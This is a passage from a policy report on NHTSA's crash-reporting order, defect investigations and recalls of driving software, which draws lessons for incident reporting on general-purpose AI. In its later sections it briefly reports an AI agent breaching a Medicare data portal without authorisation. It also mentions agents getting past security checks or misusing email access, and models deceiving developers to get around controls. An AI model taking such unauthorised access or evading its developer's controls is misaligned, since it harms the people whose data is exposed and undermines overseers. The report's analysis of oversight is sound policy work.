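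A series of tyre failures showed how much NHTSA could miss. In the 1990s the tread on some Firestone tyres began to peel off at speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, and many of the vehicles rolled over. An analyst at the insurer State Farm noticed the pattern in claims and told NHTSA in 1998, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000. Ford had meanwhile replaced tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries, and US law did not require it to tell NHTSA. The agency eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the US.

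Congress responded in November 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Manufacturers now have to tell NHTSA about safety campaigns they run abroad. Larger manufacturers must also file quarterly early warning reports, which list claims involving deaths and injuries and give counts, by component, of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. Manufacturers also report how many vehicles they made, so NHTSA can calculate, for example, the number of brake complaints per vehicle.

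Early warning reports are useful for finding defects in parts that wear out or break in large fleets. They are less useful for driving software, because an investigator cannot tell from a quarterly count what the software was doing before a crash. Regulators may also fail to use the data well. In 2015 the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that ODI did not verify the early warning data and had overlooked signs of the faulty General Motors ignition switches that killed at least 124 people.

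The vehicle safety statute also lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The agency normally uses this power to obtain a company's records about a suspected defect. In June 2021, it used the power to demand reports of future crashes.

### The Standing General Order

Before 2021, NHTSA received few prompt notices of crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and what it received varied by company. NHTSA issued the Standing General Order to fix this, which it could do without a new law or regulation.

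The Order binds only the companies on an attached list. The list had 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It includes vehicle makers, suppliers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets. Ford and the chip maker Nvidia are both on it. When a new company starts testing cars, NHTSA can add it to the list and serve it with the Order.

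NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. A company must report a crash on a public road within five calendar days if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash did any of the following:

- killed someone
- sent someone to hospital for treatment
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- set off an airbag
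- led to a vehicle being towed away (for automated driving only)

Companies must also report less serious crashes involving automated driving by the fifteenth of the following month. These are crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage, and crashes with less damage in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies have no equivalent monthly duty for crashes involving driver assistance.

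Under the 30-second rule, nobody has to decide whether the software caused a crash before reporting it. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it hears an allegation from any source, including a lawsuit, a news story or the vehicle's own data, whether or not it has checked the facts. It therefore has no legal excuse for delaying a report because its inquiry is unfinished.

Failing to report promptly, fully or truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports every month but withholds personal information. Companies may also ask it to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative, which is often what outsiders most want to read.

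NHTSA has relaxed the deadlines twice. The 2023 amendment gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged", as Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. Companies still had one day to report crashes involving a death, hospital treatment, or an injured pedestrian or cyclist, and had to update those reports on the tenth day. The 2025 amendment replaced that timetable with the present five-day deadline, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The amendment also added the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring reports of driver assistance crashes merely because a vehicle needed towing, and let one company report on behalf of several. NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

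Much of this trimming was sensible. Under the earlier versions, companies had to file a report every month even if they had nothing to report, and several might report the same crash. The longer deadline for deaths and serious injuries is harder to defend. When commenters asked in 2026 for independent verification of reports, NHTSA refused partly because it wanted to hear about crashes while the evidence was fresh, which is also a reason to prefer a one-day deadline to a five-day one.

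In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the Order in its current form, which runs until April 2028. Most of the fourteen comments it had received supported an extension, including Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which called mandatory incident reporting essential. NHTSA also plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation, and Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) found the proposal still on the department's regulatory agenda in July. Until NHTSA finishes that rule, a later administrator could end the reporting requirement by letting the Order lapse.

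NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year, including updates, or about 38 every working day. It opened roughly 33 investigations of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Foley & Lardner's *Driving Into 2026*. Its staff, which has shrunk by about a quarter since the start of 2025, therefore has to pick a small number of worrying patterns out of thousands of forms.

### Avride: a pattern of minor crashes

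Avride is a start-up whose driverless technology runs in Hyundai cars on Uber's platform. It began carrying passengers in Dallas in December 2025. On 6 May 2026, ODI opened an investigation into Avride's software after reviewing the company's reports under the Order and video of several incidents (Covington, 2026).

In the opening notice, NHTSA counted 16 crashes, all from reports under the Order and none from owner complaints or early warning reports. (Avride's later recall filing put the number at 21.) This is strong evidence of the Order's value, since the agency's older channels had apparently produced nothing on these crashes.

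Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one report, which shows how ordinary the individual crashes were. One December morning in Dallas, an Avride car started to move from the left lane into the right and collided with a heavy truck driving straight ahead in that lane. The car was travelling at 7 miles an hour, and nobody reported an injury. An investigator might reasonably ignore one such crash, but several of the others also involved changing lanes, and some involved vehicles or stationary objects ahead. NHTSA said the driving might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", according to Reuters' *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (2026).

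NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) records that the agency sent Avride a compulsory request for more information on 26 June. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because older versions of its software could change lanes or merge without leaving enough room for other traffic.

Only one of the 16 crashes injured anybody, and that person did not need hospital treatment, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. If the Order had covered only deaths and serious injuries, NHTSA would probably have received none of these reports. The low reporting threshold for automated driving let NHTSA find the fault before the software hurt anyone badly.

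The case does not show that the Order catches most faults. Nobody knows how many similar patterns ODI has overlooked, and some dangerous behaviour never leads to a crash. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), NHTSA was investigating nearly 2,900 Waymo taxis in November 2026 over reports that they had continued to pass stopped school buses illegally despite a software fix. The Order does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA can still act on information from other sources, but in May it declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

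### Cruise: a true account with the worst part missing

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

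Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles on 3 October. At meetings with officials that day, Cruise's staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback.

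The California department later said it had seen only footage that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full recording on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The federal penalties came much later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine in return for deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxi business in December.

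Together the two federal penalties came to about 1.4 percent of the Order's current maximum. Losing its California permits was a far heavier punishment for Cruise, on which General Motors had spent billions, and the state could impose it within weeks. The Order was still useful because its written duty to report fully gave NHTSA a definite violation to charge, whereas it is hard to punish a company for something its staff failed to say in a meeting.

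The Cruise case shows why an incident report needs evidence that someone other than its author can check. A complete video existed, and two regulators talked to each other. NHTSA argues that it does not rely entirely on company reports, since it also reads police reports, press coverage and complaints. That is a fair answer for a crash on a city street, where police, passers-by and an injured person can give their own accounts.

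### Crashes per mile

Suppose two companies each report ten crashes in a year. The first company's cars drove one million miles and the second's drove twenty million. Their rates are:

- First company: 10 crashes ÷ 1 million miles = 10 per million miles
- Second company: 10 crashes ÷ 20 million miles = 0.5 per million miles

The first company, with ten crashes in one million miles, crashes twenty times as often as the second, with ten in 20 million, but their entries in NHTSA's files would look equally bad. Chance cannot easily explain the difference in crash rates. If crashes occur independently, a count of ten is compatible at the 95 percent level with an underlying average of about 4.8 to 18.4. This gives 4.8 to 18.4 crashes per million miles for the first company and 0.24 to 0.92 for the second, and these ranges are far from overlapping.

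The Order does not require companies to report their mileage or the number of cars they operate. On its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for either. It also warns that companies differ in how much they learn about crashes. A car maker whose vehicles transmit data after every crash may report more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to call. Comparing raw counts would therefore make the company with better monitoring look less safe.

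When commenters asked for mileage in 2026, NHTSA replied that the Order is an early warning mechanism, not a way of comparing companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage in an investigation. This is mostly right for finding defects, since ODI did not need a rate to notice that Avride's cars kept moving into other vehicles. But without a rate it is hard to tell whether a company is improving. Avride said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, and nobody could test that claim from the Order's files alone. Under the previous generation of early warning rules, NHTSA at least collected production figures, and it has already required one company, Cruise, to report its mileage as part of a 2024 settlement.

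Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The company's own analysis found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Outsiders can compare its crashes with the public reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo, and the result also depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Even so, the distance is large enough that the finding on injuries is hard to dismiss. There is much less evidence on deaths, because at a national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths with human drivers over the same distance.

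The Congressional Research Service points out two problems with mileage. Driverless taxis work in limited areas, so their miles are hard to compare with general driving, and frequent software updates can make old miles a poor guide to how the current version drives. But everyone understands miles, and cars record them automatically.

### Incident reporting for general-purpose AI

Every reporting scheme needs rules for what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who must file it, what happens to those who don't, and who can read it. California's and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI differ considerably from NHTSA's. The EU column below combines the AI Act with the voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed.

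| | NHTSA's Order | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash with the system engaged in the previous 30 seconds, above a set severity | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
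| Deadline | Five days, or monthly for lesser crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who reports | 106 listed companies | Developers of models above a computing threshold; the public may also report | Developers of models that pose systemic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million | $1 million per violation, for the largest developers | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
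| Publication | Monthly, report by report | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | No routine publication |

California's narrow trigger fits the advice of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because earlier schemes in other fields had collected so much that important reports got lost. They also worried about cost, citing an estimate that a federal scheme for reporting cyberattacks would cost the government billions of dollars over ten years. The federal government spends far less than that on testing AI models.

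NHTSA, by contrast, started with a broad trigger, received thousands of reports and then dropped the kinds that had seldom helped an investigation. That order lets a regulator see what it is giving up, which it may never learn if it starts with a narrow trigger. If NHTSA had begun with a threshold like California's, its files would not have included Avride's crashes. But a broad trigger worked for NHTSA because crashes are easy to recognise and limited in number. A duty to report every harmful chatbot answer could produce millions of reports, more than almost any office could read. A better compromise might be a broad trigger for a few easily recognised events, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission.

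The 30-second rule is the part of the Order most worth copying. Under both the Californian and the European definitions, someone usually has to judge that the model led to the harm, and the developer is likely to make that judgement first. A rule for AI agents could instead require a report whenever a system failed or leaked data shortly after an agent had been active in it. Some of those reports would be irrelevant, as some crash reports are, but reporting would no longer depend on the developer's judgement about what its product had caused.

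NHTSA's list of companies that must report crashes is also a useful example for overseeing general-purpose AI. Avride's software drives Hyundai cars for passengers who book through Uber, and a reporting duty on the car maker alone might have missed its crashes. NHTSA avoids this by naming software suppliers and operators as well as car makers, then letting one of them report for all. Similarly, one company may train a general-purpose model, another may turn it into an agent, and a third may run the agent for its customers. The Californian and European duties fall on the model's developer, which may know little about how the other companies use it.

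The practice of publishing incident reports is harder to carry over from vehicles to general-purpose AI, because a report of how an agent got past a security check might help a criminal, while a report of a low-speed collision with a truck would not. That risk justifies withholding technical details for a time, but not the number of incidents at each company. California's anonymised summary is not required to include those numbers, and the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for theirs in November.

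Little evidence suggests that any of these features came from vehicle regulation. Bommasani and colleagues mention NHTSA's defect reporting alongside schemes for aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity, and someone drafting an AI law could have learned the general idea from any of them. Adoption of the 30-second rule would be better evidence of transfer, since NHTSA devised it for driving software, but neither California nor the EU adopted anything like it.

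### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

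The breach would probably not have been reportable in California. It killed or injured nobody, and its minor effects were far below the state's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It might have qualified if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The European definition fits better, because unauthorised access to health data could breach laws that protect fundamental rights, but it is unclear whether the EU's reporting duty applies to an incident in Australia. Any report would have gone to an office in California or Brussels, and neither law would have required the developer to tell the government whose portal was breached.

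A rule modelled on the Order would have worked better if it had been triggered by unauthorised access rather than physical impact. The developer would have had to report within five days of the first internal alert or outside allegation, even without knowing how much damage the agent had done. In fact, at least two months passed between the breach and the disclosure. The rule would also need to require the developer to send the report to the owner of the breached system. The Order has no need for this because drivers generally know when they have been in a crash.

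Even this rule would fail if the developer did not notice the breach, because the deadline starts only when it does. Crash reporting for driver assistance has the same weakness, since a manufacturer may not hear of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner calls. But the owner at least knows about the crash, while the victim of a data breach may not know it happened, and the best evidence may be in logs that the developer controls. An overseer would then lack key evidence, as California's officials did before they got the full Cruise video, and would also have no police report or injured pedestrian to raise suspicion. For AI agents, access to logs therefore matters more than a short deadline.

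### What to divide by

An overseer needs to know how much people use each model, as well as how many incidents occur. Bommasani and colleagues report that developers were least open about the downstream effects of their models, scoring 15 percent on average in this area of a 2024 transparency index. They suggest that the companies hosting models could publish regular figures on downloads, queries or users. These figures would help, but none of them measures the use of a model as well as miles measure driving.

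Consider two developers whose agents each cause ten unauthorised accesses in a year. The first developer's agents complete one million tasks averaging ten hours each, and the second's complete ten million tasks averaging six minutes:

| | Tasks | Hours of work | Incidents per million tasks | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1 million | 10 million | 10 | 1 |
| Second developer | 10 million | 1 million | 1 | 10 |

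The second developer looks ten times safer per task and ten times more dangerous per hour, and both figures are correct. Hours seem the better unit for agents, since a longer task offers more chances to do harm. But an agent that spends an hour summarising documents has fewer such chances than one with access to a hospital's records. Counting only hours with access to outside systems would be closer to what an overseer wants to measure, and developers could probably extract that figure from their logs.

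Incident rates are also harder to interpret for a general-purpose system because the mix of uses can change. If the number of conversations with a chatbot doubles because people start asking it for recipes, the rate of dangerous medical answers per conversation halves, even though the medical answers are no better. To avoid this, the overseer would have to divide medical incidents by medical conversations, and do the same for every other use it cared about. NHTSA can leave mileage out of its forms because it can ask for the figure later and expect a car company to have it. An AI overseer that waited until an investigation to ask might find that nobody had sorted the conversations by use.

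## Defect investigations and recalls

Crash reports and complaints only alert NHTSA to a possible defect. To force a manufacturer to fix a vehicle, the agency has to prove that the defect exists and is dangerous. NHTSA and its predecessor have done this work for more than half a century, so if regulating a product builds capacity anywhere, it should do so in defect investigations.

### What counts as a defect

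The 1966 Act defines "defect" circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". Judges had to supply a usable meaning, which they did mostly in cases that General Motors fought in the 1970s before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The first case concerned wheels on about 200,000 pickup trucks from the early 1960s. Some of the wheels broke, and General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with camper bodies. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause. The D.C. Circuit accepted neither argument in full. Under *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a component is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, but failures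 from ordinary ageing and wear do not count. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to show why it failed. The manufacturer can still win by proving that the failures came from unforeseeable owner abuse, and the court sent the case back to give General Motors a chance to prove this.

In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted any number that is more than negligible as a "significant number" of failures, even if it is not a substantial share of the total. In the wheel case, the government estimated that owners could document 1,503 failures among 810,000 wheels, or less than 0.2 percent.

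A defect requires a recall only if it also creates an unreasonable risk to safety. On 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, a steering part called the pitman arm could snap. General Motors argued that this happened mainly during parking and other slow manoeuvres. Its expert predicted that failures in the roughly 40,000 cars still in use would cause two more injuries and almost certainly no deaths. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), a majority of the D.C. Circuit nonetheless ruled against the company. The majority found it sufficient that General Motors had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for the models of adjacent years, that arms had failed on the road, and that a driver lost control of the car when the pitman arm failed.

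The D.C. Circuit took a similar "commonsense" approach to carburettors that could start engine fires. It held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from such a part could be unreasonable. NHTSA (2016) quotes this passage in an enforcement bulletin on automated driving.

In that 2016 bulletin, NHTSA applied the old rulings to software, which it counts as vehicle equipment. NHTSA does not need to find the faulty line of code if the record of failures is bad enough. If it knows the cause, it can call the software defective before anything has gone wrong on the road. Because foreseeable misuse counts, a driver assistance system may be defective if it lets drivers stop paying attention and then requires them to take over suddenly. This position became important for Tesla in 2023.

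The bulletin is non-binding guidance. In it, NHTSA quotes the view that a systematic defect is presumptively an unreasonable risk, without saying that this comes from one judge's partial dissent in the pitman arm case. But the bulletin's main points rest on the majority rulings.

The government did worse when it had no broken parts to show. In the 1980s it tried to prove that the brakes on General Motors' X-cars locked the rear wheels too early, and it lost. In *United States v. General Motors* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the broken wheels and steering arms of earlier cases with the circumstantial evidence in this one. A skid can also come from a wet road or a nervous driver. A bad decision by software is more like a skid than a broken wheel, so the regulator's case will often depend on getting the logs.

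### From complaint to recall

ODI has a written, five-stage procedure for deciding which complaints to pursue. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes it in detail.

1. **Data collection.** ODI receives more than 6,000 complaints a month, along with manufacturers' reports, lawsuits, news stories and tips from whistleblowers.
2. **Data review.** Screeners discard complaints that have nothing to do with vehicle safety, such as those about the quality of seat upholstery. They group the rest by possible fault, while statisticians look for outliers in the manufacturers' figures.
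3. **Issue review.** An investigator compares the vehicle with similar models, looks up precedents and scores the risk. ODI's director then decides whether to investigate.
4. **Investigation.** In a preliminary evaluation, ODI sends the manufacturer detailed questions and analyses the answers. If it needs more, it moves to an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests, surveys and questions to rival manufacturers.
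5. **Recall management.** ODI checks the manufacturer's recall report and its letter to owners, then follows how many vehicles get the repair.

Investigators score a risk by combining its severity with how often it occurs. The general version of their chart runs as follows, with frequency rising from 1 to 5:

| Can the driver notice the fault in time? | Likely injury | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
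| Hardly or not at all | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Hardly or not at all | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Yes | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Yes | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Either | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

ODI ranks a hidden fault above an obvious one that does the same harm. This is sensible because a driver who hears grinding brakes can stop the car. ODI has separate charts for particular hazards, such as loss of steering.

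Most recalls never reach the fourth stage. In 2019 ODI handled 966 recalls and opened 37 investigations. One reason is that manufacturers are themselves legally required to file a recall report within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. ODI also meets regularly with many manufacturers to discuss possible problems, and it credits these meetings for recalls rising while formal investigations fell.

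Fear of punishment probably helped too. Scovel (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects* that Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion in 2014 for misleading NHTSA and the public about its accelerator pedals. If talks fail, NHTSA can order a recall and the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce it.

Under the original 1966 Act, manufacturers only had to tell owners about a defect. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Motor Vehicle Defect Remedy Act* (1973) proposed that they also fix it for free, and Congress required this in 1974. Owners can still ignore a recall notice, which leaves many recalled vehicles on the road unrepaired.

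### What the auditors found

The Transportation Department's Inspector General has audited ODI repeatedly since 2002. These audits are the best available evidence on whether the office learns from experience, because they revisit the same weaknesses years apart.

In 2011 the auditors sampled 42 investigations and found that ODI had not always recorded what it discussed with manufacturers or why it closed a case. ODI drew up a documentation checklist and a training plan in response. Scovel, then Inspector General, warned the senators that the benefits would depend on whether ODI used the new procedures.

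The next audit followed NHTSA's mishandling of the defect in General Motors' ignition switches. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), ODI had received data on the fault as early as 2003. In 2007 General Motors sent ODI a state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which identified the switch as a possible reason the airbags had not deployed. Two employees reviewed the report, but neither noted the connection. That November, ODI considered an investigation but decided against it without recording why. The employee monitoring the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over the task.

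The auditors also found that screeners set aside about 90 percent of the roughly 330 daily complaints, and that many screeners had little or no training in the systems they covered. The auditors made 17 recommendations, according to a letter from the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) to the Senate. In a separate follow-up on the 2011 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that ODI had never carried out the training plan. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018) also criticised the last stage of the procedure.

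By then ODI had reorganised its investigative teams by manufacturer instead of by vehicle system. The staff of its main divisions grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. To see whether these changes had helped, the DOT Office of Inspector General examined a random sample of 27 of the 69 cases that ODI opened in 2018 and 2019. It also examined a non-random sample of eight of the 31 cases from 2021 to test procedures introduced in 2020. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found that ODI had missed its time targets in 26 of the 27 earlier cases and seven of the eight later ones.

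| | Target (days) | Average, 2018–2019 sample | Average, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Inquiry into an earlier recall | 120 | 488 | None sampled |
| Petition from the public | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |

The fall from 617 days to 296 may not be progress. Eleven of the older cases and four of the newer ones were still open when the auditors calculated these averages, so the figures understate how long the cases eventually took. There had also been less time for a case from 2021 to become very late.

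The extra staff did not lead to more investigations. From 2015 to 2017, ODI opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations and five engineering analyses a year. From 2018 to 2021, it averaged 17 and four. Employees blamed delays on heavy correspondence, slow approvals, extensions for manufacturers and the time managers spent wording petition rejections tactfully.

Record-keeping had hardly improved since 2011. Documents were missing from 22 of the 24 relevant files in the older sample. One investigator's handwritten notes of meetings with manufacturers were not available to colleagues. In another case, ODI held off investigating because it expected a manufacturer to act, then found four months later that the company could not remember discussing the problem.

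NHTSA accepted most of the recommendations but rejected the conclusion that poor paperwork meant poor oversight. It argued that it often gets a fault fixed long before it closes a case, and that it may keep a case open to monitor a recall. This is a fair objection to judging ODI by the length of its investigations. The low number of investigations is also weak evidence of failure, since no investigation is needed when a manufacturer recalls a car after a conversation with the agency.

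But the auditors also looked at the ten problems that ODI's own teams ranked as most urgent. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five of them. Three of those five had a red score, and NHTSA's defence does not explain why ODI had not opened an investigation into them.

ODI's legal tests, risk charts and practice of talking regularly with manufacturers outlasted the people who created them. ODI retained knowledge of individual cases much less reliably, because it kept writing procedures for recording that knowledge and then not following them. An overseer of general-purpose AI could copy the procedures quickly, but it would also have to follow them consistently, which ODI found hard.

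The EU's AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Such informal talks can work very well, but the office should write down what each developer promises and by when.

### Tesla: recalling software that drivers misuse

In August 2021, ODI began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, after cars using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. NHTSA argued that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and when it closed the investigation in April 2024, it linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. This applied the argument from the truck wheels to software. A manufacturer has to allow for the misuse it expects from some customers, whether they overload a truck or look at their phones while driving.

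Tesla's remedy was an update with more warnings and stricter checks on driver attention. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in the same month it closed the original case. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and owners had to switch on part of the remedy and could switch it off.

An inspector can check a mechanical recall by seeing whether the dealer has fitted the new part, but the Autopilot update was supposed to change how drivers behave, and nobody had agreed beforehand how much safer their driving had to become. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where Tesla's software was reportedly in use. However, the public crash reports are heavily redacted, and a count of deaths without data on miles driven cannot show whether the update helped.

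NHTSA has two further investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which still requires a driver to supervise it in privately owned cars. ODI opened the larger one, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars, on 7 October 2025 after reports that cars had run red lights and committed other traffic violations, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). EVMagz reported that the number of alleged violations soon rose from about 50 to 80, of which 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla and four from the media. Some of the early ones had all happened at one intersection in Maryland. Unlike a broken wheel, which can fail on any road, software may fail repeatedly at a particular intersection.

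The investigation has moved slowly. ODI sent Tesla NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) on 3 December, 57 days after opening the case. The answers were due on 19 January, which would have left ODI 16 days to analyse them under the 120-day target the auditors used. In March NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April for some of the answers because of the volume of data. By that date the case was 188 days old and still in its first phase. Tesla can change the software many times in that period, so ODI risks reaching a conclusion about a version that hardly anyone still uses.

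The other investigation concerns poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog. ODI opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) found that in additional crashes revealed by Tesla's answers, the software either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver too late. NHTSA also found that in each of these crashes the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had already updated the software, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it had not yet examined the update. It planned to look at how well the new version detects poor visibility, how it warns drivers and which cars can receive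 it.

Anyone can ask NHTSA to investigate a defect. In September 2026, someone petitioned the agency about Tesla's driverless taxis exceeding the speed limit in school zones and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that ODI opened a file covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency has 120 days, until late January 2027, to decide on the petition.

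Petitions can also take up a lot of time. In December, NHTSA rejected one about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas after finding no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw had caused the incidents (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). NHTSA needed NASA's help to answer the same kind of question about Toyota.

### Waymo: when the fix does not work

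Recalls should be most effective for Waymo, because its cars have no driver to blame and the company can update its whole fleet itself. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its taxis because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. International Business Times reported that NHTSA was still investigating in November 2026 because the taxis had apparently continued to pass stopped buses after the fix.

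Every car had presumably received the new software, so the recall could be complete by ODI's measure, the share of vehicles repaired, without having solved the problem. That measure is good when the repair is known to work. For driving software, the regulator needs to know how often the car still gets the situation wrong after the update.

California acted faster on another problem. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month, it had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of them with no fix yet, according to Carscoops (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

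A recall can begin before a fix exists because the five-day rule requires a company to report a defect even if it doesn't know how to repair it. Until a repair is ready, owners of an ordinary car get a warning letter. For a driverless taxi, the useful interim measure is to stop operating it where it fails, which California could order because it controls the permits. The state could take a dangerous service off the road while the federal procedure was still running, as it did with Cruise.

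An overseer of general-purpose AI would want the power to order a repair and also something like California's power. If an AI agent were misusing access to email, for instance, the overseer could have the developer switch off that access and leave the rest of the model running. The EU's AI Office, which can restrict a model's availability, may already be able to order this.

### Rules that change after each crash

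A recall fixes only one company's product, even if its rivals have the same fault. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes that NHTSA use each crash to improve the rules for everyone. Companies would have to record enough data for the agency to reconstruct any crash of an automated vehicle. NHTSA would replay the crash in its own simulator and test what would have prevented it, such as braking a second earlier. If the benefit justified the cost, the agency would change the safety standard, and all manufacturers would update their software to comply.

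Fodouop points out that NHTSA collects written accounts of crashes, even though the cars involved record millions of data points every second. Companies already use such data to replay incidents and improve their own software. A regulator with the same tools would depend much less on a manufacturer's version of events. That dependence was the weakness in both the Toyota and Cruise cases.

Fodouop underestimates how slowly federal rules change. NHTSA took nearly two decades to produce its standard for electric vehicles, and a rule for each type of crash would need a much faster legal process. A change that would have prevented one crash could also cause others, since a car that brakes sooner is easier to hit from behind. Fodouop proposes that the agency also simulate these wider effects, but the results would depend on how realistic the simulator is. In 2023, NHTSA had not yet begun to build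 the expertise for this, and its staff has shrunk since. It could hire a simulation company, as Fodouop suggests, if it kept enough engineers to check the work.

Replaying an incident may work better for language models than for cars. An investigator with the logs and the original version of a model can rerun the same conversation hundreds of times, then try it on a new version or a competitor's model, without simulating streets or pedestrians. Incidents involving AI agents are harder to recreate because the websites and files the agent encountered may have changed.

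### A harmful chatbot update, stage by stage

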